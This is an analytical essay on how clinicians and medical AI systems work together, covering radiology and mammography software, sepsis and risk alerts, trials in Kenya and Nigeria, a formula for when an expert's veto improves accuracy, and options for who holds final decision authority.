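*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. It covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight sites of one health system from 2012 to 2024. The sites installed the software between August 2019 and July 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert, but a radiologist signs the final diagnosis.

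Radiologists agreed with the software in 84% of cases when it reported a clot and 97% when it reported none. The counts suggest that this gap reflects how few scans were positive, although the paper concludes that radiologists accept the software's negative results more readily. The software alone reported a clot in 1.74% of scans and the radiologist alone in 1.57%, so the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common. But the software read nearly nine-tenths of the scans as negative, so disagreements were a much smaller share of its negative results than of its positive ones. The gap is almost the same when the comparison is reversed. The software's output matched 85% of the radiologists' positive diagnoses and 98% of their negative ones, although it had no access to their opinions.

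The change over time is more informative. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the reported clots in the first year and 12% by the second, and the rate then levelled off. So out of every 100 reported clots, radiologists came to accept about 18 that they would have rejected at first. If most of those 18 patients had clots, the radiologists had learned when to rely on the software. But if most did not, and their scans showed this, the radiologists had developed automation bias, which means following the software even when their own evidence shows it is wrong.

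The data cannot distinguish these explanations, because for most patients the only diagnosis on record is the radiologist's, and those diagnoses are what changed. The overall diagnosis rate does not help much either. Accepting 18 more of every 100 reported clots would, by itself, raise the share of scans with a clot diagnosis by about two percentage points, but that share already varied between 7% and 14% from month to month. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and lawsuits. The vendor also improved the software's interface during the study.

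Some radiologists kept disagreeing with the software. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the reported clots, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Part of this spread arises because some radiologists saw very few reported clots. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, and the software reports a clot in about one scan in nine, so they saw fewer than one reported clot each on average. A radiologist who sees two and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%. Women rejected 11.6% of reported clots and men 18.0%, but the paper makes many such comparisons, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Years of experience were not clearly related to agreement.

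The system also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had prompted an alert. Radiologists who did so for 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the reported clots. Agreement was 91% among those who did so for 26% of alerts, but 81% among those who did so for 45%. The paper suggests that the first group ignored the software, while the last scrutinised it and found reasons to disagree. If so, neglect and careful checking can produce the same override rate. However, cursor movements are a crude measure of attention, and radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so some may have already made up their minds. The paper also does not establish which group was right more often.

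After the software arrived, 30-day mortality rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, more than chance would readily explain, while one-year mortality was almost the same (11.71% before and 11.84% after). The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. The figures aren't adjusted for these differences, so the rise is not evidence that the software harmed anyone, and the figures can't establish that it was safe either.

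Follow-up scans may not settle who was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan included an AI reading, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The published percentages imply that for about 48 of them, only the radiologist reported a clot on the first scan. On the second scan, the radiologist and the software both found no clot in 54% of these patients, and only the radiologist reported a clot in another 31%. For about 26 other returning patients, only the software reported a clot on the first scan. On the second, both reported a clot in 31% of these patients and no clot in 65%.

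A clear second scan does not prove that the first diagnosis was wrong, because patients diagnosed with a clot normally receive blood thinners and the clot may have gone. Even when the AI and the radiologist had both reported a clot on the first scan, they both reported one again in only 36% of returning patients. When both find a clot on the second scan after the radiologist rejected one on the first, it may have formed between the scans. The follow-up data are too weak to favour either side, because they cover so few patients and there is no record of why doctors ordered a second scan for these patients and not for others.

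Breast screening shows more clearly how experts weigh a colleague's opinion against a machine's. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a panel then discussed the flagged women and decided which to recall. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the panel recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone and 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. Multiplying these percentages shows that about 0.5% of the radiologists' lone flags and 1.0% of the AI's led to a cancer diagnosis, even though the panel recalled women flagged only by the AI a third as often.

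The contrast is sharper when two of the three readers agreed. According to the counts in Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, the panel recalled 360 of the 629 women whom both radiologists but not the AI had flagged. At the reported rate of 2.5%, about nine of those recalled had cancer. The panel recalled only 244 of the 632 women whom one radiologist and the AI had flagged, and about 61 of those recalled had cancer. Either the panel gave too little weight to the AI, or the AI found cancers that looked harmless to human readers. Nobody can say how many of the panel's dismissals were mistakes until the trial's investigators count the cancers that surfaced later among the women it did not recall.

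### Risk scores

In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) studied a model that estimates hospital patients' risk of death and alerts the hospitalist, the doctor in charge of their care on the ward. The alert is meant to prompt a conversation about what treatment the patient wants. Between December 2020 and December 2024, doctors answered 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them, more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill. That percentage excludes alerts that doctors ignored.

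The researchers tested whether the doctors' answers improved the forecast by comparing two ways of narrowing the list of high-risk patients. One kept only patients for whom the doctor agreed with the alert, and the other raised the model's threshold from a 25% to a 50% risk of death. Both methods scored about 0.55 to 0.57 at predicting death within 30 days, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. Filtering by doctors' agreement identified more of the patients who died but also produced more false alarms. Every patient in the comparison had already passed the 25% threshold, which removed the easy cases and limited how well either method could score.

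When doctors agreed with an alert, they were much more likely to document a conversation about goals of care, refer the patient to palliative care or change the instructions on resuscitation. The study presents agreement as critical for prompting these steps, but a doctor who was already planning the conversation would also have agreed with the alert. Statistical adjustment can account for differences recorded in the chart, but not for what the doctor had noticed at the bedside. Still, the result is a reason not to judge overrides by forecasting accuracy alone. Doctors' disagreement added little information about who would die, but when they disagreed, the conversation that the alert was meant to prompt often didn't happen.

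### Bad alerts and good advice

Sepsis software shows that an override that is reasonable with one system can be dangerous with another. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. They had reason to pay them little attention. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises an outside test covering 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and had a positive predictive value of 12%. Some of its correct alerts were also of little use, since a nurse does no harm by dismissing an alert about an infection that the team is already treating. The model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection.

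Johns Hopkins developed a different sepsis system, TREWS, with sustained input from nurses and intensive care doctors. In a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between patients. The study was not randomized, and clinicians may have responded fastest to the patients who were easiest to save. Still, a nurse who had learned to ignore sepsis alerts at another hospital would be taking a serious risk by ignoring alerts from TREWS.

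The same mistake is possible within one hospital. Nanji and colleagues' reviewers approved nearly all overrides of allergy alerts and almost no overrides of kidney alerts, so a prescriber who clicks through both will usually be right about the allergy alerts and wrong about the kidney alerts. Too many irrelevant alerts can produce this habit, known as alert fatigue. A hospital that looks only at the overall approval rate of 60% couldn't tell which alerts it should switch off and which ones its doctors should follow.

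Even if clinicians are right to dismiss drug alerts habitually, that gives them no reason to distrust an AI that reads images. In the eardrum experiment, clinicians who rejected the AI's answer were right less than a third of the time. Large language models differ even more from the old drug-alert rules because they can advise on any part of a consultation, as one did when it showed clinicians red alerts in a Kenyan trial. Whether a clinician should override such an alert depends on how often that model's red alerts are right, not on how many needless paracetamol warnings the clinician has seen.

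## Testing whether expert and AI together do better than either alone

Most hospitals let a clinician overrule the software on the assumption that the two together will make fewer mistakes than either would alone. People in medical computing have long called this assumption the "fundamental theorem of informatics". *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that recent results contradict it, because AI systems have outscored people using those same systems on complex reasoning tasks. Override records can't settle the question, since they rarely show what would have happened if nobody could overrule the software. Settling it takes an experiment with at least two arms, and preferably three: the expert alone, the AI alone, and the expert with the AI.

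### What a veto has to achieve

An expert with a veto corrects some of the AI's wrong answers and spoils some of its right ones. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the expert corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the expert spoils. The veto raises accuracy when c(1 − a) is larger than sa, which rearranges to

c / s > a / (1 − a)

If the AI is right in 80% of cases, an expert who reviews its answers improves on them overall only if the expert is more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right answer to a wrong one. The expert must be more than 19 times as likely if the AI is right in 95% of cases, and more than 99 times if it is right in 99%. When a hospital installs a more accurate version of the AI, an expert who used to improve its answers can therefore start to make them worse, even if the expert's judgement has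 not changed.

In the Barrett's oesophagus experiment by Roser and colleagues, the AI was right in about 881 of 1,034 readings, and the endoscopists' final answers were wrong in about 165 of those (19%). The AI was wrong in about 153 readings, and the endoscopists ended up right in 50 to 55 of them (about a third). They were less than twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. To match the AI's accuracy, they needed to be nearly six times as likely. The AI alone was 85% accurate, and the endoscopists who saw its answers were about 74% accurate.

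A veto that lowers accuracy can be worth keeping if the mistakes it prevents are much worse than the ones it adds. Suppose the AI is 95% accurate and the expert is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The prevented mistakes would then have to do more than 9.5 times as much harm, on average, as the added ones. That might be true for a drug dose that could kill, but probably not for a choice between two similar antibiotics.

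### Controlled experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, their average score together would be at about the 41st percentile of the scores of the better one alone.

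Vaccaro and colleagues found opposite effects within this average. Combining people and AI improved performance where the people were better than the AI, and reduced it where the AI was better. A likely reason is that people lean towards their own judgement, which does little harm when they are the better judge. But nobody assigned tasks to the two groups at random, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the result.

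Newer experiments have not reversed the result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a self-updating review in which AI agents find, read and pool new studies under a preregistered protocol. In October 2026 it put the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps that of the earlier estimate, so the shortfall may not have grown.

Reviews of healthcare studies can seem more positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, most of which reported benefits for human-AI teams, though they usually measured short-term task performance and seldom what happened to patients. The disagreement is largely about what to compare the team with. A meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less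 often than expected.

Four experiments that made all three comparisons show how both statements can be true. The best known is a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases based on real patients, some with GPT-4 and some without. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) gives the median scores as 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it. Physicians with only their usual resources scored 74%. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* is a much smaller comparison, with five cases. The figures for Barrett's oesophagus and for Yi and colleagues' eardrum photographs are calculated from the counts in those studies.

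| Task | Experts alone | AI alone | Experts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Barrett's oesophagus videos | 69% | 85% | 74% |
| Eardrum photographs | 64% | 95% | At most 93% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine plans (points) | 29.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 |

In all four studies, the experts did better with the AI than without it, but they never beat the AI alone. How far they fell short when they made the final decision varied widely. Physicians using GPT-4 closed about a ninth of the gap between their unaided scores and the model's, the endoscopists about a third, and the readers of eardrum photographs perhaps nine-tenths. In the Chinese medicine study, the difference between the AI and the physicians who used it could easily be due to chance.

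Goh's trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Its physicians also had no particular skill with such tools, and many participants in studies of this kind had never used an advanced model. A doctor who asks a chatbot one narrow question gets much less from it than a researcher who pastes in the whole case. So the 76% may reflect inexperience more than any lasting limit on how well doctors and AI can work together.

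Inexperience does less to explain why radiologists don't consistently benefit from seeing an AI's estimate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their readings, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so. The researchers traced this to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence.

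The main mistake was giving the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 4, or 20%, and the AI reports a finding that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If that is new evidence, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. A radiologist who gives the finding half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only three, the square root of nine, and gets 3 to 4, or 43%.

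The radiologists also overlooked that the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. If the AI reacted to the same shadow that the radiologist had already counted, its finding might multiply the odds by two instead of nine, and the correct odds would be 2 to 4, or 33%. This mistake makes people trust the AI too much, so simply telling radiologists to trust the software more would correct the other error but make this one worse.

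Most of the newest studies compare AI with doctors but don test the two working together. Brodeur and colleagues, in Science (2026), compared a reasoning model with physicians, partly on 76 emergency cases, and the model did better. Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* objects that this was a retrospective second-opinion exercise at one academic centre. It also cites a study published 17 days earlier, in which Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 models at each step of diagnosis and judged them not ready for clinical decisions. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (October 2026) reported that a system simulating a panel of experts was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Results like these raise the accuracy a in the formula, and so the standard a reviewing doctor has to meet, but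 they give no information about c or s.

### The argument against physician review

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay by Emanuel and three co-authors, uses this pattern to argue against physician review. It claims that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: eliciting information, listing possible diagnoses, specifying tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. It predicts that the gap will widen because models are improving quickly while doctors who rely on them may lose skill. It then generalises from experiments in medicine and elsewhere that an AI consistently better than humans alone is also better than humans and AI together. If so, a physician who stays to correct the AI's errors would make care worse.

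There is plenty of evidence for the first premise, but most of it comes from written or acted cases. Medical Economics lists the main studies. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. An earlier Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but those physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Epocrates reports that in 159 simulated consultations, treatment was appropriate in 90% of cases with AMIE, Google's conversational system, and 37% with primary care physicians.

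One of the cited studies, a 2023 randomized trial, did involve patients and a real decision. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Some of that difference probably comes from the AI being available every day, unlike appointments. That faster result still benefits the patient, and having a doctor approve each adjustment could easily remove the benefit.

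Vaccaro and colleagues' split and two other observations support the generalisation about teams. The first is that about 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, the rejection of advice that is more reliable than one's own judgement. This aversion is strongest among highly trained people. The second comes from chess, where Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 programs alone were better than the best human-computer teams.

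But in chess both players see the whole board, so a human partner can contribute only judgement, and that contribution shrinks to nothing as the program improves. A nurse may see a dialysis catheter that the software has no record of. For errors caused by missing information like this, c in the formula can stay high however good the software's reasoning becomes. The essay's claim that reviewers make things worse is therefore stronger where the AI has all the relevant information than where someone still has to examine the patient.

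The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and concedes that a few recent studies still found physicians equal or better. Two authors have a commercial stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of the AI clinic company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla invests in Curai and OpenAI. Their stake is a reason to check which evidence the authors dismissed. They dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But the essay also relies on models that have since been replaced. Old results probably understate what current models can do alone, and they don't measure how well doctors would supervise current models.

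### Replies to the argument

John Whyte of the American Medical Association objected that some of the studies the essay cites were simulations instead of blinded experiments, and that some contradicted its conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wired's reporting. Emanuel replied that the essay makes a prediction about medicine four years from now. That is a fair defense of a prediction, but a hospital that removes the physician's veto this year needs evidence about current systems.

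Whyte also asked, in Axios, whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would not, but their reluctance doesn't show which arrangement would keep more of them alive. A hospital could accept the association's view of AI as an assistive tool and still find that its doctors do harm when they override it.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* raises a stronger objection, based on decades of attempts to improve the quality of care. Hospitals have often measured processes, such as whether a doctor followed a guideline, because outcomes take longer and cost more to measure. Some of those processes turned out to have little to do with how patients fared. Most studies in which AI outperforms doctors also measure processes, so Ranji wants trials that compare outcomes, patients' experience and unintended harm in real clinics.

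Another objection, from Vinay Prasad, is that in every study where a model outperformed physicians, a human expert had first assembled, checked and edited the facts of the case. He adds that AMIE beat doctors in simulations but scored 56% on 100 real patients, with a physician supervising each conversation. The drop gives his objection some support, but real cases are harder for doctors too, and the figure would be more informative if we also had the score of doctors who had seen the same 100 patients.

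Wachter pointed to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less well when laypeople described the case than when it received a prepared summary. In a reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond that the laypeople were passing on somebody else's symptoms, and that one of them reduced "the worst headache of my life" to a bad headache. They argue that a real patient would not have made that mistake. The omission matters because a sudden headache of that kind can be a sign of bleeding around the brain.

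Their best counterexample is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. The AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, and a physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. The complaint about prepared cases doesn't apply here, because the AI collected its own facts. But the physicians had access to the AI's recommendation and may not have read it. If many of them didn't, the study compares AI with doctors working alone, and it can't show that doctors who considered the AI's advice made worse recommendations than the AI did.

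### The Kenyan trial

The largest test in ordinary clinics took place in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Nature Medicine, 2026). Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an AI assistant and 51 to work without it.

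The assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the record as the officer filled it in and showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one, with written advice. This feedback appeared automatically, and officers could ignore it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had the AI.

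Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were about 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect, or slight harm.

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups of patients came from different clinics. The clinic called Zimmerman supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows what such an imbalance can do:

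| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The failure rate is a quarter lower with the AI at each clinic but higher with the AI overall, because most of the AI's patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. The trial's statistical model adjusts for differences between clinics and between individual officers, some of whom will have more failures whatever software they use. This explanation remains an inference without the number of failures in each group at each clinic. The adjusted figure is still the better guide because it comes closer to comparing patients seen at the same clinic.

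The paper adds that the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model behind those estimates pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average. The researchers had also planned the trial to be only large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The notes showed clearer gains. A panel of six family physicians rated records from 2,000 visits, and officers with the AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, treatment plan and the completeness of the note. There was no detectable change in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure. The AI cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

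The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. It rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged only 28.4% of their decisions justified, and the counts in the paper's flow chart show how that verdict varied with what the officer did:

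| Officer's response | Cases | Decision judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it in part | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The Boston pharmacists, by contrast, judged 81.6% of the overrides they reviewed appropriate. A clinician who dismissed this system's alerts as readily as older drug alerts would reject a lot of sound advice. Some red alerts may have been premature, though, because the software ran whenever the officer moved on from a field, perhaps before the note was complete. The panel also saw only the record, so an officer with a good but unwritten reason would have looked negligent.

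Ranji cites this trial as a case where the process improved and the outcome did not. The first half is right, but the second is too strong, since the interval leaves room for odds of failure up to 45% lower. Supporters of autonomous AI could say that the officers wasted good advice. But the trial had no group in which the AI's advice took effect without an officer's approval, so it can't show whether more obedience would have helped. What Agweyu and colleagues tested was adding AI to a clinician, which is a different experiment from adding a clinician to AI. (Two of the paper's authors hold stock options in the company that runs the clinics, and OpenAI gave that company computing credits and technical guidance, but had no role in the study.)

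### The Nigerian study

A smaller study in Kano, Nigeria, looked more closely at whether people can pick out the good advice. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, followed 660 patients at two clinics in the first half of 2025. A community health worker, again with a three-year diploma, saw each patient and drafted a care plan. An LLM commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

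The health workers reported that the system helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate for the revised plans was less than one percentage point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, while the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose by about a quarter.

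To find out why, Abaluck and colleagues used a newer LLM to sort the recommendations by whether they would bring the plan closer to the physician's. The original model made 3.8 recommendations per patient. About 53% would have moved the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. The health workers followed 34% of all recommendations. Of those they followed, 58% were ones that moved the plan closer to the physician's, barely more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random.

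Per patient, health workers followed an average of 0.74 of the 1.98 recommendations that pointed towards the physician's plan (37%) and 0.44 of the 1.32 that pointed away from it (34%), so they hardly separated good advice from bad. This supports the doubts about human review raised in the JAMA essay, although the health workers had far less training than the physicians the essay is about. In 77% of cases, they said they would normally have referred the patient to a physician.

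The same counts give a rough estimate of the effect of following every recommendation: 1.98 steps towards the physician's plan and 1.32 away, a net gain of 0.66 per patient, compared with the 0.30 that the health workers achieved. For laboratory tests alone, following every recommendation would have made matters worse, with 0.37 steps towards the plan and 0.49 away. The counts give trivial and vital changes equal weight, and the physician's plan is an imperfect standard because two good physicians will differ on some prescriptions. Still, the comparison suggests that the value of letting health workers reject recommendations can vary between parts of a single care plan.

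Laboratory results provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. The LLM's comments led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, which found one case of each. Of the 49 patients whose tests indicated anaemia, the physicians had ordered a test for four, the same number as the health workers before they saw the comments. In one case, the LLM correctly advised confirming that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker, who was supposed to check the advice, mistakenly deleted the test and kept the malaria drug in the plan. The patient turned out to have malaria.

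### Evidence from written records

Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians who had never met the patients to judge 59 of the cases from the examining physician's note and the test results. In their ratings, the AI's comments cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. In the ratings of the physicians who had examined those 59 patients, the drop was 4 points, which could easily be chance. The two groups agreed on whether a plan would cause short-term harm only slightly more often than if they had been guessing.

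Most of the difference seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to act on it, and the academic reviewers gave much more credit for this than the examining physicians did. The LLM's instructions had described high blood pressure as a low priority at these clinics unless the patient showed signs of severe heart disease. The reviewers may have been right, because they had more training and untreated high blood pressure does damage over years. But the examining physicians may also have been right that a patient who came about something else would not take the tablets.

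It is hard to find what a health worker missed by reading only their note. If they never ask about a symptom, the LLM receives a coherent but incomplete account, and it can improve the written plan without getting closer to what is wrong with the patient. When the LLM received the physician's account of the symptoms and examination instead, its suggestions about tests moved closer to the physician's choices. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that conflicted with the physician's, so missing information was only part of the problem.

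This is a reason to trust the most striking Kenyan results less. The finding of better notes and the figures of 91.8% for sound advice and 28.4% for justified decisions all come from physicians reading records, the method that made the AI look better in Kano. An officer who had examined the child may have had a reason, which reviewers could not see, to ignore a red alert. This problem affects the count of treatment failures less, because that count began with telephone calls to the patients.

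## Choosing who has the final say

In the Kenyan and Nigerian studies, clinicians decided whether to follow the software's advice. A hospital can give software more power, up to letting it act without anyone's approval. The six arrangements below cover most of the possibilities, in order of how much power the AI has.

| Arrangement | Who can stop whom | How fast | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
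| Advice only | The clinician can ignore the AI, which can stop nothing | At once | Good advice goes unread |
| Advice that needs a reason | The clinician can go ahead after stating why | Seconds | Clinicians enter anything to get past it |
| Hard stop | The AI blocks an order until a second person permits it | However long it takes to reach that person | A patient who needs the treatment waits |
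| Second reader with arbitration | Neither side can settle the case, and a third party decides | Minutes to days | Arbitrators side with colleagues or have too many cases |
| AI decides unless a clinician vetoes | The clinician can stop the AI before a deadline | Until the deadline | Nobody looks, and silence counts as approval |
| AI decides alone | Nobody can stop a single decision, but the hospital can switch the system off | After the fact | One error reaches many patients |

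Required reasons are often of little use. In the primary care study of interaction alerts, prescribers rarely typed their own explanation. Reasons become more useful when someone acts on them, such as a pharmacist who reads them before dispensing the drug.

If everyone is too busy to respond, a hard stop leaves the patient without the treatment, while a veto lets the AI's plan go ahead. Suppose a doctor has until noon to object to 200 prescription renewals, opens 30 of them and vetoes three. The record will show 197 approvals, including 170 renewals that nobody read.

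If the AI decides alone, a faulty update can cause the same mistake at every hospital that uses the software before anyone notices. Laws and professional rules also restrict this in many places.

A hospital can give the same system different powers over different decisions. It could let sepsis software summon a nurse to the bedside without anyone's approval but leave decisions about fluids to clinicians. A power can also be limited to one direction, such as starting a review but not cancelling it. It would make sense to give both the software and the radiologists that limited power in the trauma department where fractures reported only by the software were as reliable as those reported only by radiologists.

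### A trial of a hard stop

Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, compared an almost complete block on prescribing a drug combination with standard practice. Their trial began in August 2006 at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia and randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of the two conditions. The combination was warfarin, a blood thinner, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together can cause severe bleeding.

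The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded that way to 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57.2%) and 20 of 148 without it (13.5%). But the trial ended early, in February 2007, because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately (the antibiotic for two and warfarin for two).

At the control group's rate, the 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses, so the block added about 85. That is one harmful delay for about every 21 combinations it prevented, or for fewer than 21 if some clinicians placed the order again after ten minutes. If fewer than one in 21 of those combinations would have caused harm as serious as the delays, the block did more harm than good. The headline results don't show whether it did, because they count orders, not bleeds.

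The delays were also partly avoidable. No rule can foresee every patient for whom a dangerous drug is still the best one, so a hard stop needs exceptions and a route of appeal. Exceptions let predictable cases through without an appeal, such as an infection that no other suitable antibiotic would treat. For the rest, a named pharmacist or senior doctor should be able to lift the block at any hour, and should have to answer within a time limit suited to the drug. The hospital must also decide what happens if nobody answers. If waiting for the drug is more dangerous than the interaction, the order should go through with a warning. If pharmacists grant nearly every appeal, the block is mostly delaying good orders and should become a soft stop.

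Making a system's block easy to override is also risky. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, recall the 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They add that researchers have hardly studied cases in medicine where overruling a correct AI harmed a patient. An appeal against a block should therefore go to a second person, because the person who was blocked has already decided that the block is a mistake.

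### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening had a procedure for disagreements before AI arrived. In the UK, two people read each mammogram. If they disagree about recalling the woman for more tests, the case goes to arbitration, where other readers or a panel decide. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to recall her. Software can replace one reader without any new procedure.

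Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres to test replacing the second reader with Google's software. Several of the authors work for Google. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer in the 39 months after screening. One arm combined the decisions of the two original readers, and the other combined the first reader's decision with the software's output. Pairs of readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules.

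After arbitration, the two arms performed almost equally. Sensitivity was 48.0% with two human readers and 49.2% with the AI, and specificity was 96.5% and 96.8%, respectively. Sensitivity looks low because the count includes cancers that were detected long after the screening.

The gap between the arms was much wider before arbitration. The published percentages imply that the human-AI pairs flagged 124 of the 371 cancers that surfaced later, while the human pairs flagged 51. Arbitration reduced those numbers to 31 and 21, so the arbitrators dismissed most of the cancers that the software might have helped doctors find early.

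That doesn't mean they should simply have trusted the software. They overruled about 2,400 of its recalls, and 93 of those women had cancer or developed it. Recalling all 2,400 would have meant about 25 needless recalls for each cancer, compared with four for each cancer among the women the AI arm did recall. The software had also marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 missed cases where experts had recorded the tumour's position.

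The arbitrators could also see earlier mammograms, which the software did not analyse. A shadow that has not changed since an earlier mammogram is usually reassuring, but it may have misled them here. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women with cancer, compared with 50% of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm.

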